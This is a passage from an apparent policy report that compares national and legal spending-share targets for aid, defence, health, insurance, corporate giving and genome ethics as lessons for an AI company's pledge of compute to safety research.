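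Donors gave $174.3 billion in 2025, or 0.26 percent of their combined national income, according to the OECD's *Preliminary official development assistance levels in 2025* (2026). Only Norway (1.03 percent), Luxembourg (0.99), Sweden (0.85) and Denmark (0.72) exceeded the target. Aid fell by 23.1 percent in real terms from the year before, the largest drop on record, and the United States accounted for three quarters of the drop. In its *ODA projections for 2026 and the near‑term* (2026), the OECD expects aid to fall further, to 0.21 percent of national income by 2028. That projection uses an older way of counting loans, under which the 2025 figure was 0.25 percent. The OECD lists pressure to spend more on defence among the causes of the decline.

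### Donors decide what counts as aid

The numerator of the aid target is official development assistance, or ODA. To qualify, money must come from a government or official agency, go to a listed developing country or an approved international body, and have the development and welfare of poor countries as its main purpose. Loans qualify only if their terms are softer than the market's. The donor governments whose spending is measured set these rules themselves, through the OECD's Development Assistance Committee.

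This arrangement has advantages over letting a company define its own safety spending. A donor that wants a new kind of spending to count has to persuade other governments, and the committee publishes the resulting rules, whereas OpenAI broadened what counted toward its pledge in a letter and a social media post. But if most donors gain from a looser rule, few have a reason to object.

Refugee costs are the best-known case. Since 1988 the committee has let donors count some of the cost of supporting refugees and asylum seekers during their first year in the donor country, even though the money never leaves that country. The OECD's *In-donor refugee costs in official development assistance (ODA)* restates the official rationale that such support may be a form of humanitarian assistance. The aid analyst Bhushan recounts that some donors thought counting it damaged the credibility of aid statistics,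 and that the committee's statistics group debated removing it in 2001, but the proposal failed.

Refugee costs were then a small part of aid. They grew from 4.8 percent of aid in 2014 to 10.8 percent in 2016, according to the research institute IISD, as large numbers of refugees reached Europe. They reached 17.3 percent in 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and were still 13.2 percent, or $23 billion, in 2025. Without them, donors would have given about 0.23 percent of their national income in 2025 instead of 0.26 percent. A writer on the OECD's blog admitted that no one had envisaged refugee costs as a major part of aid (OECD (2023)).

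Germany missed the 0.7 percent aid target in 2017 because its refugee costs fell, according to Devex, a news site about development. Those costs count as aid even though the money is spent at home, so a fall in arrivals was enough to change Germany's result, regardless of its projects abroad.

The UK opposed the 1988 rule and reported no refugee costs as aid until 2010. Between 2020 and 2023, its reported costs rose from £628 million to £4.3 billion, or from 4.3 to 27.9 percent of its aid. The main reason was the long-term use of hotels, which by October 2022 cost £6.8 million a day. ICAI found that the interior ministry had less incentive to find cheaper housing because it could draw on the aid budget without limit. Since the government was also trying not to exceed its overall aid target, spending on hotels reduced the money available for programmes overseas by the same amount.

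Refugee costs are like the cost of safeguards at an AI company, because the spender would have to pay much of them even without a pledge. Donors found two partial remedies. In 2017 the committee clarified that food and shelter may count but the costs of integrating refugees into the economy may not, and it urged members to estimate costs conservatively. But few donors track what they spend on each refugee, and most rely on models that are hard for outsiders to verify. Sweden adopted a simpler remedy by capping refugee costs at 8 percent of its aid budget. A company could similarly cap how much of a safety pledge it may meet with safeguards.

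The rules for counting loans as aid changed with the figures for 2018. Before then, donors counted the full loan when they paid it out and subtracted repayments as they came in. A loan qualified only if at least 25 percent of it amounted to a gift, calculated at a 10 percent discount rate. A discount rate sets how much less a future payment is worth than the same payment today. Since the change, donors have counted only the estimated gift, known as the grant equivalent, which is the value of the loan minus the discounted value of its expected repayments.

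Suppose a government lends a middle-income country $100 million for 20 years at 5 percent interest, with the principal due at the end. If 5 percent is also the market rate, the loan contains no gift. But at a discount rate of 7 percent, one of the committee's three rates, the repayments are worth about $79 million today, so the lender can report a gift of $21 million.

This is the main complaint of Simon Scott, a former head of the committee's statistics division. In *A note on current problems with ODA as a statistical measure* (2019), he argued that the fixed rates of 6, 7 and 9 percent were so high that donors could report aid even on loans at market terms. He also objected that the committee had introduced the new method before agreeing how to treat debt relief and loans to private companies, so the headline figure added together different kinds of quantity. The definition of aid had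 grown from about 80 words to almost 800.

The OECD (2025) replies that there is no universal benchmark for how generous a loan is, that the new rates are lower than the old 10 percent, and that fixed rates stop a loan from qualifying one year and failing the next. The rules for the poorest countries also became stricter. Devex's *Rules on loans as aid are changing* explains that a $10 million loan to a low-income country used to count in full if 44 percent of it was gift, but now counts as zero because the threshold is 45 percent.

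Scott is right that donors can report a gift where there is none, and fixed rates make this hard to avoid whenever market rates are lower. But in 2025 the new method raised total aid by only 1.6 percent compared with the cash method. It changed some countries' figures far more, raising Japan's by 19.9 percent and lowering Canada's by 28.5 percent. It raised Norway's by 9.9 percent, but under the cash method Norway would still have been at about 0.94 percent of national income, well above the target.

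The committee has since settled the two questions Scott said it had left open, agreeing on debt relief in 2020 and on private-sector lending in 2023. A critic of the debt-relief agreement told Devex that the discount rates already allow for the risk of default, so a donor that later forgives the loan counts the same risk twice. He worried that some countries would approach 0.7 percent by inflating their figures without providing more money.

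### Britain's legal target

In 2015 the UK made the aid target a legal duty, two years after first reaching it. Section 1 of the *International Development (Official Development Assistance Target) Act 2015* requires the responsible minister to ensure that aid equals 0.7 percent of national income in every calendar year. If the government's annual report shows that the target was missed, section 2 requires the minister to explain why in a statement to Parliament, referring where relevant to economic circumstances, fiscal circumstances such as the effect on taxes and borrowing, or events abroad. The statement must also describe any steps the minister has taken to meet the target the following year.

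Under section 3, that statement is the only means of holding the government to account, and missing the target does not affect the lawfulness of anything anyone does. The Act imposes no fine and does not require the government to make up the shortfall later.

For several years the UK government hit the target almost exactly. It treated 0.7 percent as both a minimum and a maximum and aimed to hit it to two decimal places, which left a margin of about £100 million either way. Officials adjusted the total in December by moving payments to international bodies before or after the new year. They could do this without changing any department's budget because the aid target runs by calendar year and the UK's financial year ends in April. ICAI thought the practice mostly harmless before the pandemic, since recipients could usually use the money just as well a few weeks earlier or later.

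In 2020 national income, the denominator of the aid target, fell by 5.9 percent. Earlier forecasts had predicted a larger fall, so the aid ministry cut about £2.5 billion from its plans during the year. It then found it had cut too much and restored some of the money, leaving a reduction of £1.43 billion. A company that promises a share of current compute would face the opposite problem if its capacity grew faster than expected, because its safety teams would suddenly need more experiments to run.

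The government spent only 0.5 percent in 2021 and said it would return to 0.7 percent once it was not borrowing for day-to-day spending and public debt was falling relative to the economy. Parliament approved these conditions by 333 votes to 298. In February 2025 Prime Minister Keir Starmer announced a further cut to 0.3 percent by 2027 to pay for defence. Aid in 2025 was 0.43 percent of national income, according to Nation.Cymru's *Minister declines to commit to maintaining slashed level of aid spending*.

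Ministers still make the statements the Act requires. In July 2025 Baroness Chapman, the development minister, reported that the government had missed the target in 2024 and gave fiscal circumstances as the reason (*0.7 per cent of GNI on ODA target 2024*, UK Parliament, 2025). She added that the official forecast did not show the government meeting its tests during the current Parliament. A year later, *UK aid spending to 2029*, by the watchdog ICAI, found no evidence of planning for a return to 0.7 percent.

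Whether this is lawful is disputed. The government points out that the Act expressly allows for the target to be missed and that Parliament approved the tests. Some legal experts answer that the Act allows exceptional misses but not a plan to miss the target for years. The Hansard Society, which studies Parliament, asked whether the law becomes meaningless if a minister can override it with a statement. In 2021 the High Court refused to hear a challenge from the International Planned Parenthood Federation, a charity that had lost funding, because it found that the government was acting within the Act. The ONE Campaign, an anti-poverty group, threatened a new case in 2025, arguing that the cut to 0.3 percent is a lasting change of priorities and no longer a response to an emergency.

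The Act cannot have caused the rise to 0.7 percent, because the rise came first. It may have helped to hold spending at that level until 2020, but it did not keep it there through the first severe recession. Its lasting effect is that a minister must publicly acknowledge and explain the miss every year, which OpenAI has not had to do.

### NATO's 2 percent and the Hague commitment

In 2006, defence ministers of NATO, the military alliance of North American and European countries, agreed a guideline of spending 2 percent of gross domestic product (GDP) on defence. Heads of government made it a pledge at their Wales summit in 2014, after Russia annexed Crimea, according to NATO. The share is a country's defence spending divided by its GDP for the same year, so the amount pledged grows with the economy.

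Only three NATO members met the 2 percent guideline in 2014, and all members reported meeting it in 2025, according to Defence Matters. Full compliance came 19 years after the guideline was set and 11 years after the pledge. European members and Canada raised their annual defence spending by 106 percent in real terms between 2014 and 2025, NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, wrote in his annual report. In 2025 they spent $574 billion, 20 percent more than the year before.

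The target seems to have done little by itself, since ministers agreed to it in 2006 and almost no ally was meeting it by the Wales summit in 2014. Then the danger from Russia grew and, later, the United States put pressure on its allies. President Trump repeatedly demanded that they spend more (Al-Monitor, 2026) and hinted that the US might leave the alliance, according to The Brussels Times' *Big rise in defence spending by NATO members in 2025*. The US accounts for about 60 percent of NATO's total defence spending, so its allies had good reason to take the hint seriously.

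Fear of Russia would probably have raised defence budgets without any pledge, so it is hard to judge how much the pledge added. The biggest spenders relative to GDP are Poland (4.3 percent), Lithuania (4), Latvia (3.74) and Estonia (3.42), which all border Russia and would have reason to spend heavily whatever NATO had agreed. But Spain, Portugal, Canada, Belgium and Albania all reported exactly 2 percent. Five countries with such different economies and neighbours are unlikely to have arrived at the same figure by judging their own military needs. The target, or pressure to meet it, very likely raised their reported spending, though some of the increase could have come from counting existing items more generously.

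Governments have an incentive to count that way. NATO has a common definition of defence spending, which excludes civil defence and payments for war damage, but borderline items can still be disputed. ICAI describes Starmer's plan of February 2025 as raising British defence spending to 2.5 percent of GDP by 2027. The House of Commons' *UK to reduce aid to 0.3% of gross national income from 2027* gives the figure as 2.6 percent, including the intelligence services. The extra tenth of a percentage point appears to be existing spending relabelled as defence under the wider definition.

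The same plan shows that a government can fund one share pledge by breaking another. Britain broke an aid target it had put into law to move toward a defence target it had promised its allies. The finance ministry calculated that holding aid at 0.3 percent instead of 0.5 would save £6.5 billion, equal to the planned increase in defence spending.

At a summit in The Hague in June 2025, NATO members pledged to spend 5 percent of GDP on defence and security by 2035, with 3.5 percent for core defence and 1.5 percent for "broader defence and security". Three members already met the core target in 2025. The broader category is more loosely defined and could include a good deal of spending that governments would have done anyway. Civil defence, for example, does not count toward the old 2 percent target but would be an obvious candidate for the broader category. A road that both tanks and lorries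 use could reasonably count in full, in part or not at all.

Suppose a country spends 2 percent of GDP on core defence and already spends another 1 percent on civil defence, port security and protecting its computer networks. If all of that qualifies, it can report 3 percent on the day it signs. It then has to add 2 more points, 1.5 in core defence and 0.5 in the broader category. Splitting the pledge at least prevents a country from counting broader spending, such as money for roads, toward the core target. An AI company could likewise pledge one share for safety research and another for safeguards.

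Peer pressure depends on members being able to compare their spending, and NATO publishes the figures. ICDS (2026), an Estonian defence think tank, calculated from NATO's July 2026 spending report that Europe and Canada could together outspend the US by the end of the decade if trends continue. It argues that doing so sooner would send Washington an important signal, so some members' defence spending is partly meant to show the US that they are spending.

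### Fifteen percent for health

On April 27, 2001, African governments meeting in Abuja, Nigeria, promised to allocate at least 15 percent of their national budgets to health. In 2021, only two of the African Union's 55 members, Cabo Verde and South Africa, met the target, according to an analysis cited by Human Rights Watch (2024).

Other sources agree that compliance is rare but differ on which countries comply. *African Countries Still Underfunding Health by as Much as 50 Percent* (Waruru, 2025) lists Rwanda, Botswana and Cabo Verde among the few that have consistently met the target. Voronoi, a data visualisation site, used World Health Organization figures to identify six countries that reached 15 percent between 2001 and 2021, but Rwanda and Botswana are not among them. An article from HEJNU, a network of Ugandan health journalists, reports that none of the countries at a recent summit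 in Kampala had met the target consistently.

Estimates of the average differ too. WHO Africa puts government health spending in its region at about half the target, or roughly 7.5 percent of budgets, while ONE Data, the ONE Campaign's statistics service, puts it at around 6 percent for Africa. The two averages may cover different countries or years. Waruru's article also opens by describing the pledge as 15 percent of GDP rather than of the government budget. In a country where the government spends a fifth of GDP, 15 percent of the budget is only 3 percent of GDP.

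Donor money is a bigger problem for the numerator. A government might raise 100 units of its own revenue and spend 8 of them on health, while foreign donors add 9 units for health through its budget. If the donor money counts, health receives 17 of 109 units, or 15.6 percent, and the government has met the target. If not, the share is 8 percent. Money that donors pay directly to clinics may not appear in the budget, so two countries with the same hospitals and the same donors can report very different shares. This may explain some of the disagreement over which governments have complied.

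The distinction matters more now that aid is falling. Malawi and South Sudan each get about 60 percent of their health funding from abroad, and the OECD projects that health aid from individual donor countries will fall by 50.8 percent for Malawi and 42.4 percent for South Sudan between 2024 and 2026. A government that had met the Abuja target with donors' help could miss it without cutting its own spending. If it spent much more of its own revenue to replace the lost aid, its reported share might stay the same.

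The share of a budget spent on health is also a poor measure of how much care people can get, because 15 percent of a very small budget is still very little. ONE Data uses two other benchmarks, $86 of government health spending per person in low-income countries and 5 percent of GDP. A government can raise health's share of its budget by cutting other spending, without spending more on health, but these two benchmarks are harder to meet that way.

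African health ministers renewed the 15 percent pledge in Kampala. Renewing a promise is easy, and the Abuja record seems to show no pressure like that faced by NATO's members. Patients lose most when a government misses the target, and they have much less influence over a finance ministry than an ally with a large army does.

### Why only the defence target was met

| | Aid | Defence | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
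| Formula | 0.7 percent of national income | 2 percent of GDP | 15 percent of the national budget |
| Origin | UN resolution, 1970 | Guideline 2006, pledge 2014 | Abuja Declaration, 2001 |
| Latest count | 4 of 34 donors (2025) | All members, by their own reports (2025) | 2 of 55 countries (2021) |
| Main issue of definition | Refugee costs from 1988; loans from the 2018 figures | A looser 1.5 percent category from 2025 | Whether donor money counts |
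| Main pressure on spending | Campaigners and other donors | Russia and the United States | Health ministers and campaigners |

NATO's members met their target late, when they faced an outside threat and pressure from a partner they needed. Each member is safer if the others have stronger armies, so each has a reason to check the others' figures. Poor countries would gain from more aid but can do little to a donor that cuts it. Donors can embarrass one another, but this did not stop the five largest from all cutting aid in 2025, the first time they had done so in the same year.

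These records are an imperfect guide to what an AI company will do. National statisticians calculate GDP for many purposes besides defence pledges, and a government cannot easily keep the figure secret or replace it with a more convenient one. A company controls both its safety figure and the total used to calculate the share, and it can withhold both. Parliaments and auditors also examine government budgets, and officials usually have to record spending whether or not it helps them meet a target. The disputes over refugees and loans became public because donors reported those items separately. If a company published only a total for safety, critics could not see what it included.

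When the denominator is measured also matters much less for a government than for OpenAI, because GDP usually changes by only a few percent a year.

AI companies could press one another to meet their pledges, as allies do over defence spending, since each would probably like its rivals to move chips from capabilities research to safety. But they cannot see one another's allocations, and a company that accused a rival of falling short would invite questions about its own. Some pressure could come from staff, who can leave, or from investors and governments, who can ask for figures as a condition of their support. So far this pressure has been weak in OpenAI's case, since US senators asked for a figure and did not get one.

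A company can shift resources faster than a government can. Its chief executive can reassign chips within a quarter, whereas the UK took eight years to raise aid from 0.47 to 0.7 percent of national income. A company may need that speed, because NATO's members took almost three times as long to meet the Wales pledge as OpenAI allowed for its entire pledge.

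## Spending shares fixed by law: insurance, company giving and genome ethics

Some spending shares are required by law. US health insurers must spend at least 80 or 85 percent of their premiums on care or refund the difference. India requires large companies to spend 2 percent of their profits on social causes. The US Congress reserved 5 percent of the genome budget at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research agency, for research on ethical and legal questions.

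All three rules directed money to their intended purpose, but the insurance rule also raised medical costs, and the Indian rule led some generous companies to give less.

| | US health insurers | Large Indian companies | NIH genome research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required share | 80 or 85 percent | 2 percent | 5 percent |
| Numerator | Medical claims and quality improvement | Listed social purposes | Research on ethical and legal issues |
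| Denominator | Premiums, less taxes and regulatory fees | Average profit over three years | The genome centre's yearly budget |
| What follows a miss | A refund to customers | Until 2021 an explanation; since then a transfer of the unspent money | No penalty; the director can ask for an exception |

### Refunds from health insurers

The US Affordable Care Act of 2010 requires health insurers to meet a minimum medical loss ratio, which is roughly the share of premiums that an insurer spends on its customers' care. The minimum is 80 percent for plans sold to individuals and small employers and 85 percent for plans sold to large employers. Administration, marketing and profit have to come out of the rest.

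The ratio is calculated as follows:

(claims + quality improvement) ÷ (premiums − taxes and regulatory fees)

Suppose an insurer collects $108 million in premiums for individual plans in one state and pays $8 million in taxes and fees. It spends $77 million on claims and $1 million on improving the quality of care. Its ratio is 78 ÷ 100, or 78 percent. That is 2 points below the 80 percent minimum, so the insurer owes its customers 2 percent of $100 million, or $2 million.

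Regulators average the results over three years. If the insurer's ratios were 78, 80 and 85 percent on equal premiums, the average would be 81 percent and the insurer would owe nothing. Averaging protects an insurer from owing refunds just because its customers were unusually healthy for one year. It also delays refunds and can send them to the wrong people. *2026 Medical Loss Ratio Rebates* (McGough, Ortaliza and Cox, 2026) reports that refunds were highest in 2020, at $2.5 billion, and 2021, at $2.1 billion, largely because insurers had made high profits in 2018. Each refund goes to people who had coverage in the latest of the three years, so someone who overpaid in 2018 and then changed insurers could miss out.

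Insurers refunded $14.4 billion between 2012 and 2025 and expected to pay about $759 million more in 2026. The 2025 refunds totaled $1.64 billion for about 8.6 million people, an average of $192 each, according to *Total Medical Loss Ratio (MLR) Rebates in All Markets*, a data table from the health policy research group KFF. Alabama accounted for $182 million of that total, and Alaska had no refunds.

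The refund seems to have made a large difference to compliance. Cicala, Lieber and Marone point out in *Regulating Markups in U.S. Health Insurance* (2018) that 29 states had minimum ratios before the federal rule. In states that set the minimum for individual plans at 75 percent or higher, more than 40 percent of coverage in 2010 was in plans that missed it. State officials used forecasts of the ratio when approving premium increases, but did not enforce the minimum against actual results.

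The federal rule took effect in 2011 and applies to insurers' actual results. In 2010, 52 percent of people with individual coverage had an insurer that was below the rule's 80 percent minimum. By 2013 this had fallen to 30 percent, and customers of insurers still below the minimum were due refunds. The comparison suggests that a required share achieves little if nobody checks the final figures, but it is not a clean test of enforcement because most states had set much lower minimums.

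### The argument over "quality improvement"

Congress let insurers count spending on quality improvement so that the rule would not discourage it. This category includes programmes to prevent medical errors and hospital readmissions. The dispute is about how much of an insurer's overhead counts as quality improvement. The salary of a nurse who phones patients after an operation clearly counts, but it is less clear whether the cost of her office and her manager's salary do.

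Insurers have a strong incentive to stretch the definition because each dollar they relabel cuts their refunds by a dollar. The insurer in the example could avoid its $2 million refund by relabelling $2 million of office costs as quality improvement. In 2022 the federal health department limited quality improvement spending to costs directly related to improving care, after finding that some insurers had included overhead. It also stopped insurers from counting bonuses to doctors and hospitals unless the bonuses depended on documented standards of care.

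Relabelling was probably never the main way insurers met the minimum. Quality improvement was only about 1 percent of premiums in 2010, as Cicala and colleagues note, so an insurer that suddenly reported several times as much would have attracted attention. They also found that all the permitted adjustments to the ratio together gave insurers that would otherwise have owed a refund only 2 percentage points more than they gave other insurers. Two points would help an insurer just below the minimum, but the average shortfall was about 8 points.

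### Why medical costs rose

Congress wanted the rule to lower premiums, but an insurer below 80 percent can raise its ratio either by charging less or by paying out more.

The rule caps the share of premiums that an insurer can keep for administration and profit, but sets no limit in dollars. An insurer that pays $80 in claims can charge $100 and keep $20. If claims rise to $88, it can charge $110 and keep $22, provided customers will pay the higher price.

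Cicala and colleagues put this into a simple model. An insurer would pay β for each dollar of coverage if it made no attempt to control costs. By bargaining with hospitals and checking claims, it can reduce this cost by e, although the effort itself costs money. The rule requires that

β − e ≥ kp

where p is the price and k is the minimum ratio, here 0.8. When an insurer is right at the minimum, its price is (β − e) ÷ 0.8. Every dollar it saves on claims then forces it to cut its price by $1.25. Unless the lower price brings in enough new business, the insurer is worse off for having saved the dollar, even before it pays for the effort. Without the rule it could have kept the saving.

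To test the prediction, they used insurers' annual financial reports from 2005 to 2013. They compared insurers whose average ratio in 2006–2010 was below the new minimum with insurers already above it, and checked whether the gap between the two groups changed after 2010. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes lasting differences between insurers and changes that affected all of them equally. The main analysis covers 184 insurers in the individual market.

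The low-ratio insurers raised their ratios by 7.3 percentage points relative to the others, nearly all of their average shortfall, mostly by paying out more in claims. The increase in their claims per customer averaged about 7 percent over the three years, growing from about 5 percent in 2011 to 11 percent in 2013. Premiums did not change measurably in the main estimate. In a second estimate, which accounted for how far below the minimum each insurer had been, premiums fell in 2011, but more than half of that effect had gone by 2013. In the market for employers' plans, claims rose by about 2 percent, but that estimate is too imprecise to rely on.

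Sicker customers are unlikely to explain the rise in claims at the low-ratio insurers. Other parts of the Affordable Care Act, such as the right of people under 26 to stay on their parents' plans, took effect at about the same time and could have changed who enrolled. But even if enrolment at these insurers had grown by 20 percent, the new customers would have had to cost 42 percent more than the existing ones to explain the rise, and young adults usually cost less.

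It is harder to tell whether customers were worse off. Higher claims could mean that insurers bargained less hard with hospitals, or that they covered more of each bill. Marone told the American Economic Association that some of the increase had very likely reduced what patients paid themselves. The study had no data on the terms of individual plans, so it could not measure how much.

Research managers under a minimum share face a similar incentive. If an AI company has to use 20 percent of its compute for safety, and its safety team finds a way to run the same experiments on half the chips, the measured share falls to about 11 percent. The company then has to run more safety experiments or leave the old ones inefficient. Good new experiments would be a benefit, and a company that has kept its safety researchers short of chips probably has plenty to run, but wasteful experiments count just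 as much toward the minimum.

### India's 2 percent rule

Section 135 of India's Companies Act 2013 applies to any company with a net worth of at least 5 billion rupees (about $77 million), sales of at least 10 billion rupees (about $154 million) or a net profit of at least 50 million rupees (about $770,000). The dollar figures use the exchange rate in Dharmapala and Khanna (2016), *The Impact of Mandated Corporate Social Responsibility*. Roughly half of the companies in that paper's data meet the profit threshold.

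A company that exceeds any one of the thresholds must spend at least 2 percent of its average profit over the previous three years on corporate social responsibility (CSR). If it made 100, 200 and 300 million rupees in those years, its average profit is 200 million and it must spend at least 4 million. The law lists the purposes that qualify, including education, health, the environment and poverty reduction.

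The exclusions are stricter than anything in OpenAI's pledge. Companies cannot count spending they would have made in the normal course of business, or projects that benefit only their own employees. Measures directly related to the business, such as reducing its own pollution, do not qualify either, according to Chhaochharia, Sen and Xu (2022), in *Regulation-induced CSR*. An AI company under an equivalent rule could not count the filters on its own products. It might also be unable to count research on controlling its own models, which a safety pledge is meant to fund, so an exclusion this broad suits charitable giving better than AI safety spending.

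For the first six years, the law let a company spend less than 2 percent if its board gave reasons, an approach known as comply-or-explain. A company that neither spent the 2 percent nor gave reasons risked a fine of 10,000 rupees (about $154), plus 1,000 rupees for each further day. The authorities punished almost nobody, and CSR spending did not need an external audit.

Even so, total reported spending roughly tripled in the law's first year, rising by about 100 billion rupees in the sample that Chhaochharia and colleagues studied. Afterwards, many companies' spending clustered at almost exactly 2 percent, which it had not done before.

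Some of this increase may reflect new reporting rather than new spending, since most companies did not have to disclose CSR spending before the law took effect. To check whether companies had really spent the money, Chhaochharia and colleagues looked at schools, because education received 35 percent of reported spending. They compared districts within the same state and at a similar stage of development. Each extra million rupees of reported education spending was associated with 138 more children enrolled for a year, six more teachers and four more toilets. That is about 7,200 rupees per child, less than half of what state governments typically spent.

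Districts where companies had made large profits before the law could expect more money under it, and enrolment there rose faster only after the law took effect. Almost all of the gains were in private schools that receive no government support, which suggests that state spending did not cause them. But rising family incomes could also send children to private schools, so this evidence is weaker than the timing. The results make it unlikely that most of the reported money was fictitious.

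Many of the largest companies still used the option to explain. In the first year, about a third of the 53 large companies for which Dharmapala and Khanna had usable data spent 2 percent or more, and nearly all the others gave reasons. Some wrote that the requirement was new or that they had struggled to find worthy causes in time, and others promised to make up the shortfall later. Two years after the law took effect, 37 of India's 100 largest companies still spent less than 2 percent, according to Columbia Business School.

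Companies may also have paid for part of the spending out of their advertising budgets. Among companies subject to the law, the proportion that advertised fell, and news of the plan in 2010 reduced share prices mainly at companies that did no advertising. Both findings fit the idea that advertisers could replace some publicity with charity that carried their name, although the evidence for this is not strong among smaller companies. To the extent that it happened, the charity was new but cost the companies less than the amount recorded in their accounts.

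### How a minimum became a maximum

Before the law, some large Indian companies already spent more than 2 percent on CSR. Dharmapala and Khanna could follow them because India's stock market regulator had asked the 100 largest listed companies to disclose their CSR spending a year early. Complete data existed for 55 profitable companies.

| Spending before the law | Companies | Average share of profit, 2014 | Average share of profit, 2015 | Total, 2014 (billion rupees) | Total, 2015 (billion rupees) |
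|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2 percent | 45 | 0.8% | 1.5% | 14.1 | 22.6 |
| 2 percent or more | 10 | 2.7% | 2.2% | 16.4 | 13.0 |

The ten generous companies cut their spending by 3.4 billion rupees, which offset 40 percent of the increase from the other 45. Total spending by all 55 rose by only about 16 percent. It tripled in the wider sample. The difference is partly because these companies were already giving a lot and partly because they had to report their spending in both years.

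Ten companies is a very small sample, and there was no comparison group because the law applied to every large company. The ten might have had an unusually generous year in 2014 and then returned to normal, an effect called regression to the mean. Dharmapala and Khanna tested for this by looking at companies that had started between 1 and 2 percent. The typical company had spent about 1 percent, so regression to the mean should have lowered spending in this group, but it rose. The test provides little direct evidence about the ten high spenders. Better evidence of the law's effect is that companies converged from both sides on 2 percent, which had no special importance before the law.

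A larger study, Rajgopal and Tantri's *Does a Government Mandate Crowd Out Voluntary Corporate Social Responsibility?* (2023), also found that companies that had given voluntarily before the law reduced their CSR spending after it. According to Columbia Business School, an early version of the paper put the drop at 67 percent, but the school's later research brief, *What Happens When CSR Is Mandated?* (2022), gives 33 percent. Chhaochharia and colleagues cite a version with 27.8 percent. All three versions show a substantial fall, but the estimate varies too much between them to support precise forecasts.

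The brief also claims that the law reduced total CSR spending. This conflicts with both of the other Indian studies, and the brief's only supporting figure is the drop among companies that had been spending the most. Total spending very probably rose, though by less than the reported figures suggest.

The cuts have several possible explanations. Before the law, a company could stand out by giving 4 percent when most gave nothing. Once everyone had to give 2 percent, it would have had to give much more to stand out as clearly. Rajgopal and Tantri found that the former high spenders increased their advertising, which fits this explanation. Companies may also have come to see the legal figure as the proper amount, and some managers may have lost interest once giving became a duty. One executive quoted in the Columbia brief said that boards now ask "does it count as CSR" and whether it meets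 the legal requirements.

The insurance rule does not seem to have led insurers above the minimum to cut their ratios. Insurers below the minimum moved up to it, but the distribution of ratios above it hardly changed between 2010 and 2013. Insurers probably had high ratios because of competition or because they were non-profit organisations, and the rule changed neither. A minimum therefore seems most likely to reduce spending where a company exceeds it for the sake of its reputation. AI companies do some of their safety spending for this reason, using it to recruit researchers and reassure governments. If a law required 5 percent from everyone, a company spending 8 percent for these reasons might decide that 5 was enough.

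### From explaining to paying

In 2021 India began requiring companies to hand over unspent money instead of letting them explain why they had not spent it. Parliament had passed the changes in 2019 and 2020, and they took effect with new rules on January 22, 2021, according to Vinod Kothari Consultants' *FAQs on CSR 2021 Amendments* (2021).

A company that falls short must now transfer the difference to one of the public funds listed in the Act. If the money is for an ongoing project, the company can put it in a special account and spend it over the next three financial years. Anything left after that also goes to a public fund. The law firm Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas notes that the 2019 amendment punished violations with fines of up to 2.5 million rupees for companies and possible imprisonment for officers. The 2020 amendment replaced the prison terms with financial penalties.

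The change removes the financial benefit of underspending. Under the old rule, a company that had to spend 4 million rupees but spent only 1 million could keep the other 3 million by giving an excuse. Now it has to give up the money either way, so it may as well choose the projects itself. The government does not have to judge excuses.

The Ministry of Corporate Affairs also closed some easy ways to reach 2 percent. Since January 2021, companies have not been able to count contributions to another organisation's endowment, according to AZB & Partners' *FAQs on Corporate Social Responsibility* (2021). Such contributions might sit in a bank account for years. The ministry's guidance also implies that money paid to a charity to carry out projects on a company's behalf counts only once the charity has used it, as Conventus Law (2021) explains, although the law gives companies no clear way to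 recover unused money.

A compute pledge needs the same distinction. A company could assign 20 percent of its chips to a safety team that has too few engineers to use them, and report that it had met the target. Counting the chip-hours the team used would prevent this, though it might also encourage the team to run pointless jobs at the end of the quarter.

The studies of company behaviour use data from before 2021, so they cannot show how much the compulsory transfer added. The transfer should mostly affect companies that spend less than 2 percent, and it gives those that spend more no reason to keep doing so.

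### The genome project's share for ethics

The Human Genome Project, which ran from 1990 to 2003, was an international effort to read the complete sequence of human DNA. In the United States, the NIH and the Department of Energy paid for it. James Watson, the first head of the NIH's genome office, announced in 1988 that part of the budget would go to studying the project's ethical, legal and social implications (ELSI). The NIH began with about 3 percent and soon raised its share to 5, while the Department of Energy stayed at around 3.

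The genome ethics rule is the closest of the three to a safety share at an AI company, because the people developing the technology set aside part of their own research budget from the start to study the harm it might do.

Congress made the NIH's share compulsory in the NIH Revitalization Act of 1993, which requires the genome centre to make at least 5 percent of its budget available for research on ethical and legal issues. The director can be excused for a year by certifying to Congress that too few proposals on ethics met the NIH's normal standards of scientific review. Neither of the other rules allows for the possibility that a fixed share could exceed the amount of good work available. To use the exception, the director must state publicly that the money could not be well spent.

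The two agencies spent roughly the promised 3 to 5 percent. The American project cost about $3 billion, so this would come to between $90 million and $150 million. Most of it paid for grants to university researchers in law, philosophy, medicine and the social sciences. The researchers studied the privacy of genetic information, discrimination by insurers and employers, the introduction of genetic tests into medical practice, and how to get proper consent from people who give DNA for research.

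Critics complained that the research had little influence, not that the agencies had withheld the money. Grant holders published papers, but nobody had to act on them, and the programme had no authority over how the sequencing went ahead. In 1992 a House of Representatives committee criticised the lack of any clear route from the research to government policy. The programme also depended on the agencies running the genome project, which made it awkward to question whether parts of the project should happen at all. A joint working group was supposed to give policy advice, but the agencies dissolved it in 1997 after disagreements about its role.

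Defenders of the programme point to its effect on legislation. In the mid-1990s the working group recommended barring health insurers from using genetic information to deny coverage or set premiums. Congress adopted limited protections in 1996 and much broader ones in the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008. A task force that grew out of the programme also led the government to set up an advisory committee on genetic testing. It is hard to know how much of this would have happened without the programme, since patients' groups and many politicians wanted the same protections, but it probably helped to have researchers who had studied the subject for years before the law passed.

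The programme's critics and defenders are partly discussing different effects. The programme seems to have had some influence on how society used genetic information, but very little on the sequencing itself. That was arguably acceptable for genome research, because most of the risks lay in how insurers, employers and doctors would use the results. With advanced AI, some of the risk comes from training and testing the models, as the Hugging Face breach showed. A safety team with a guaranteed share of the chips could find a serious problem and still be unable to delay a training run.

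The genome share was also easier to deliver because ethics researchers needed money for salaries and travel and did not compete with the sequencing laboratories for machines. Safety researchers at an AI company, by contrast, want the same chips as everyone else there.

### Which features of the rules mattered

The evidence best supports an automatic consequence for spending less than the fixed share. The state and federal insurance rules used the same kind of ratio, but only the federal rule led to refunds based on what insurers had actually spent. These refunds go to millions of customers, who have a reason to want them, and grow with the shortfall. A flat fine big enough to matter to a large company could ruin a small one. The closest equivalent for an AI company would be to give unused safety compute to outside researchers.

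India is a partial exception, because companies there increased their spending even though the penalty was tiny and the authorities hardly ever imposed it. The companies did have to publish what they spent and explain any shortfall in their annual reports, which may explain some of the increase among those that care about their reputation.

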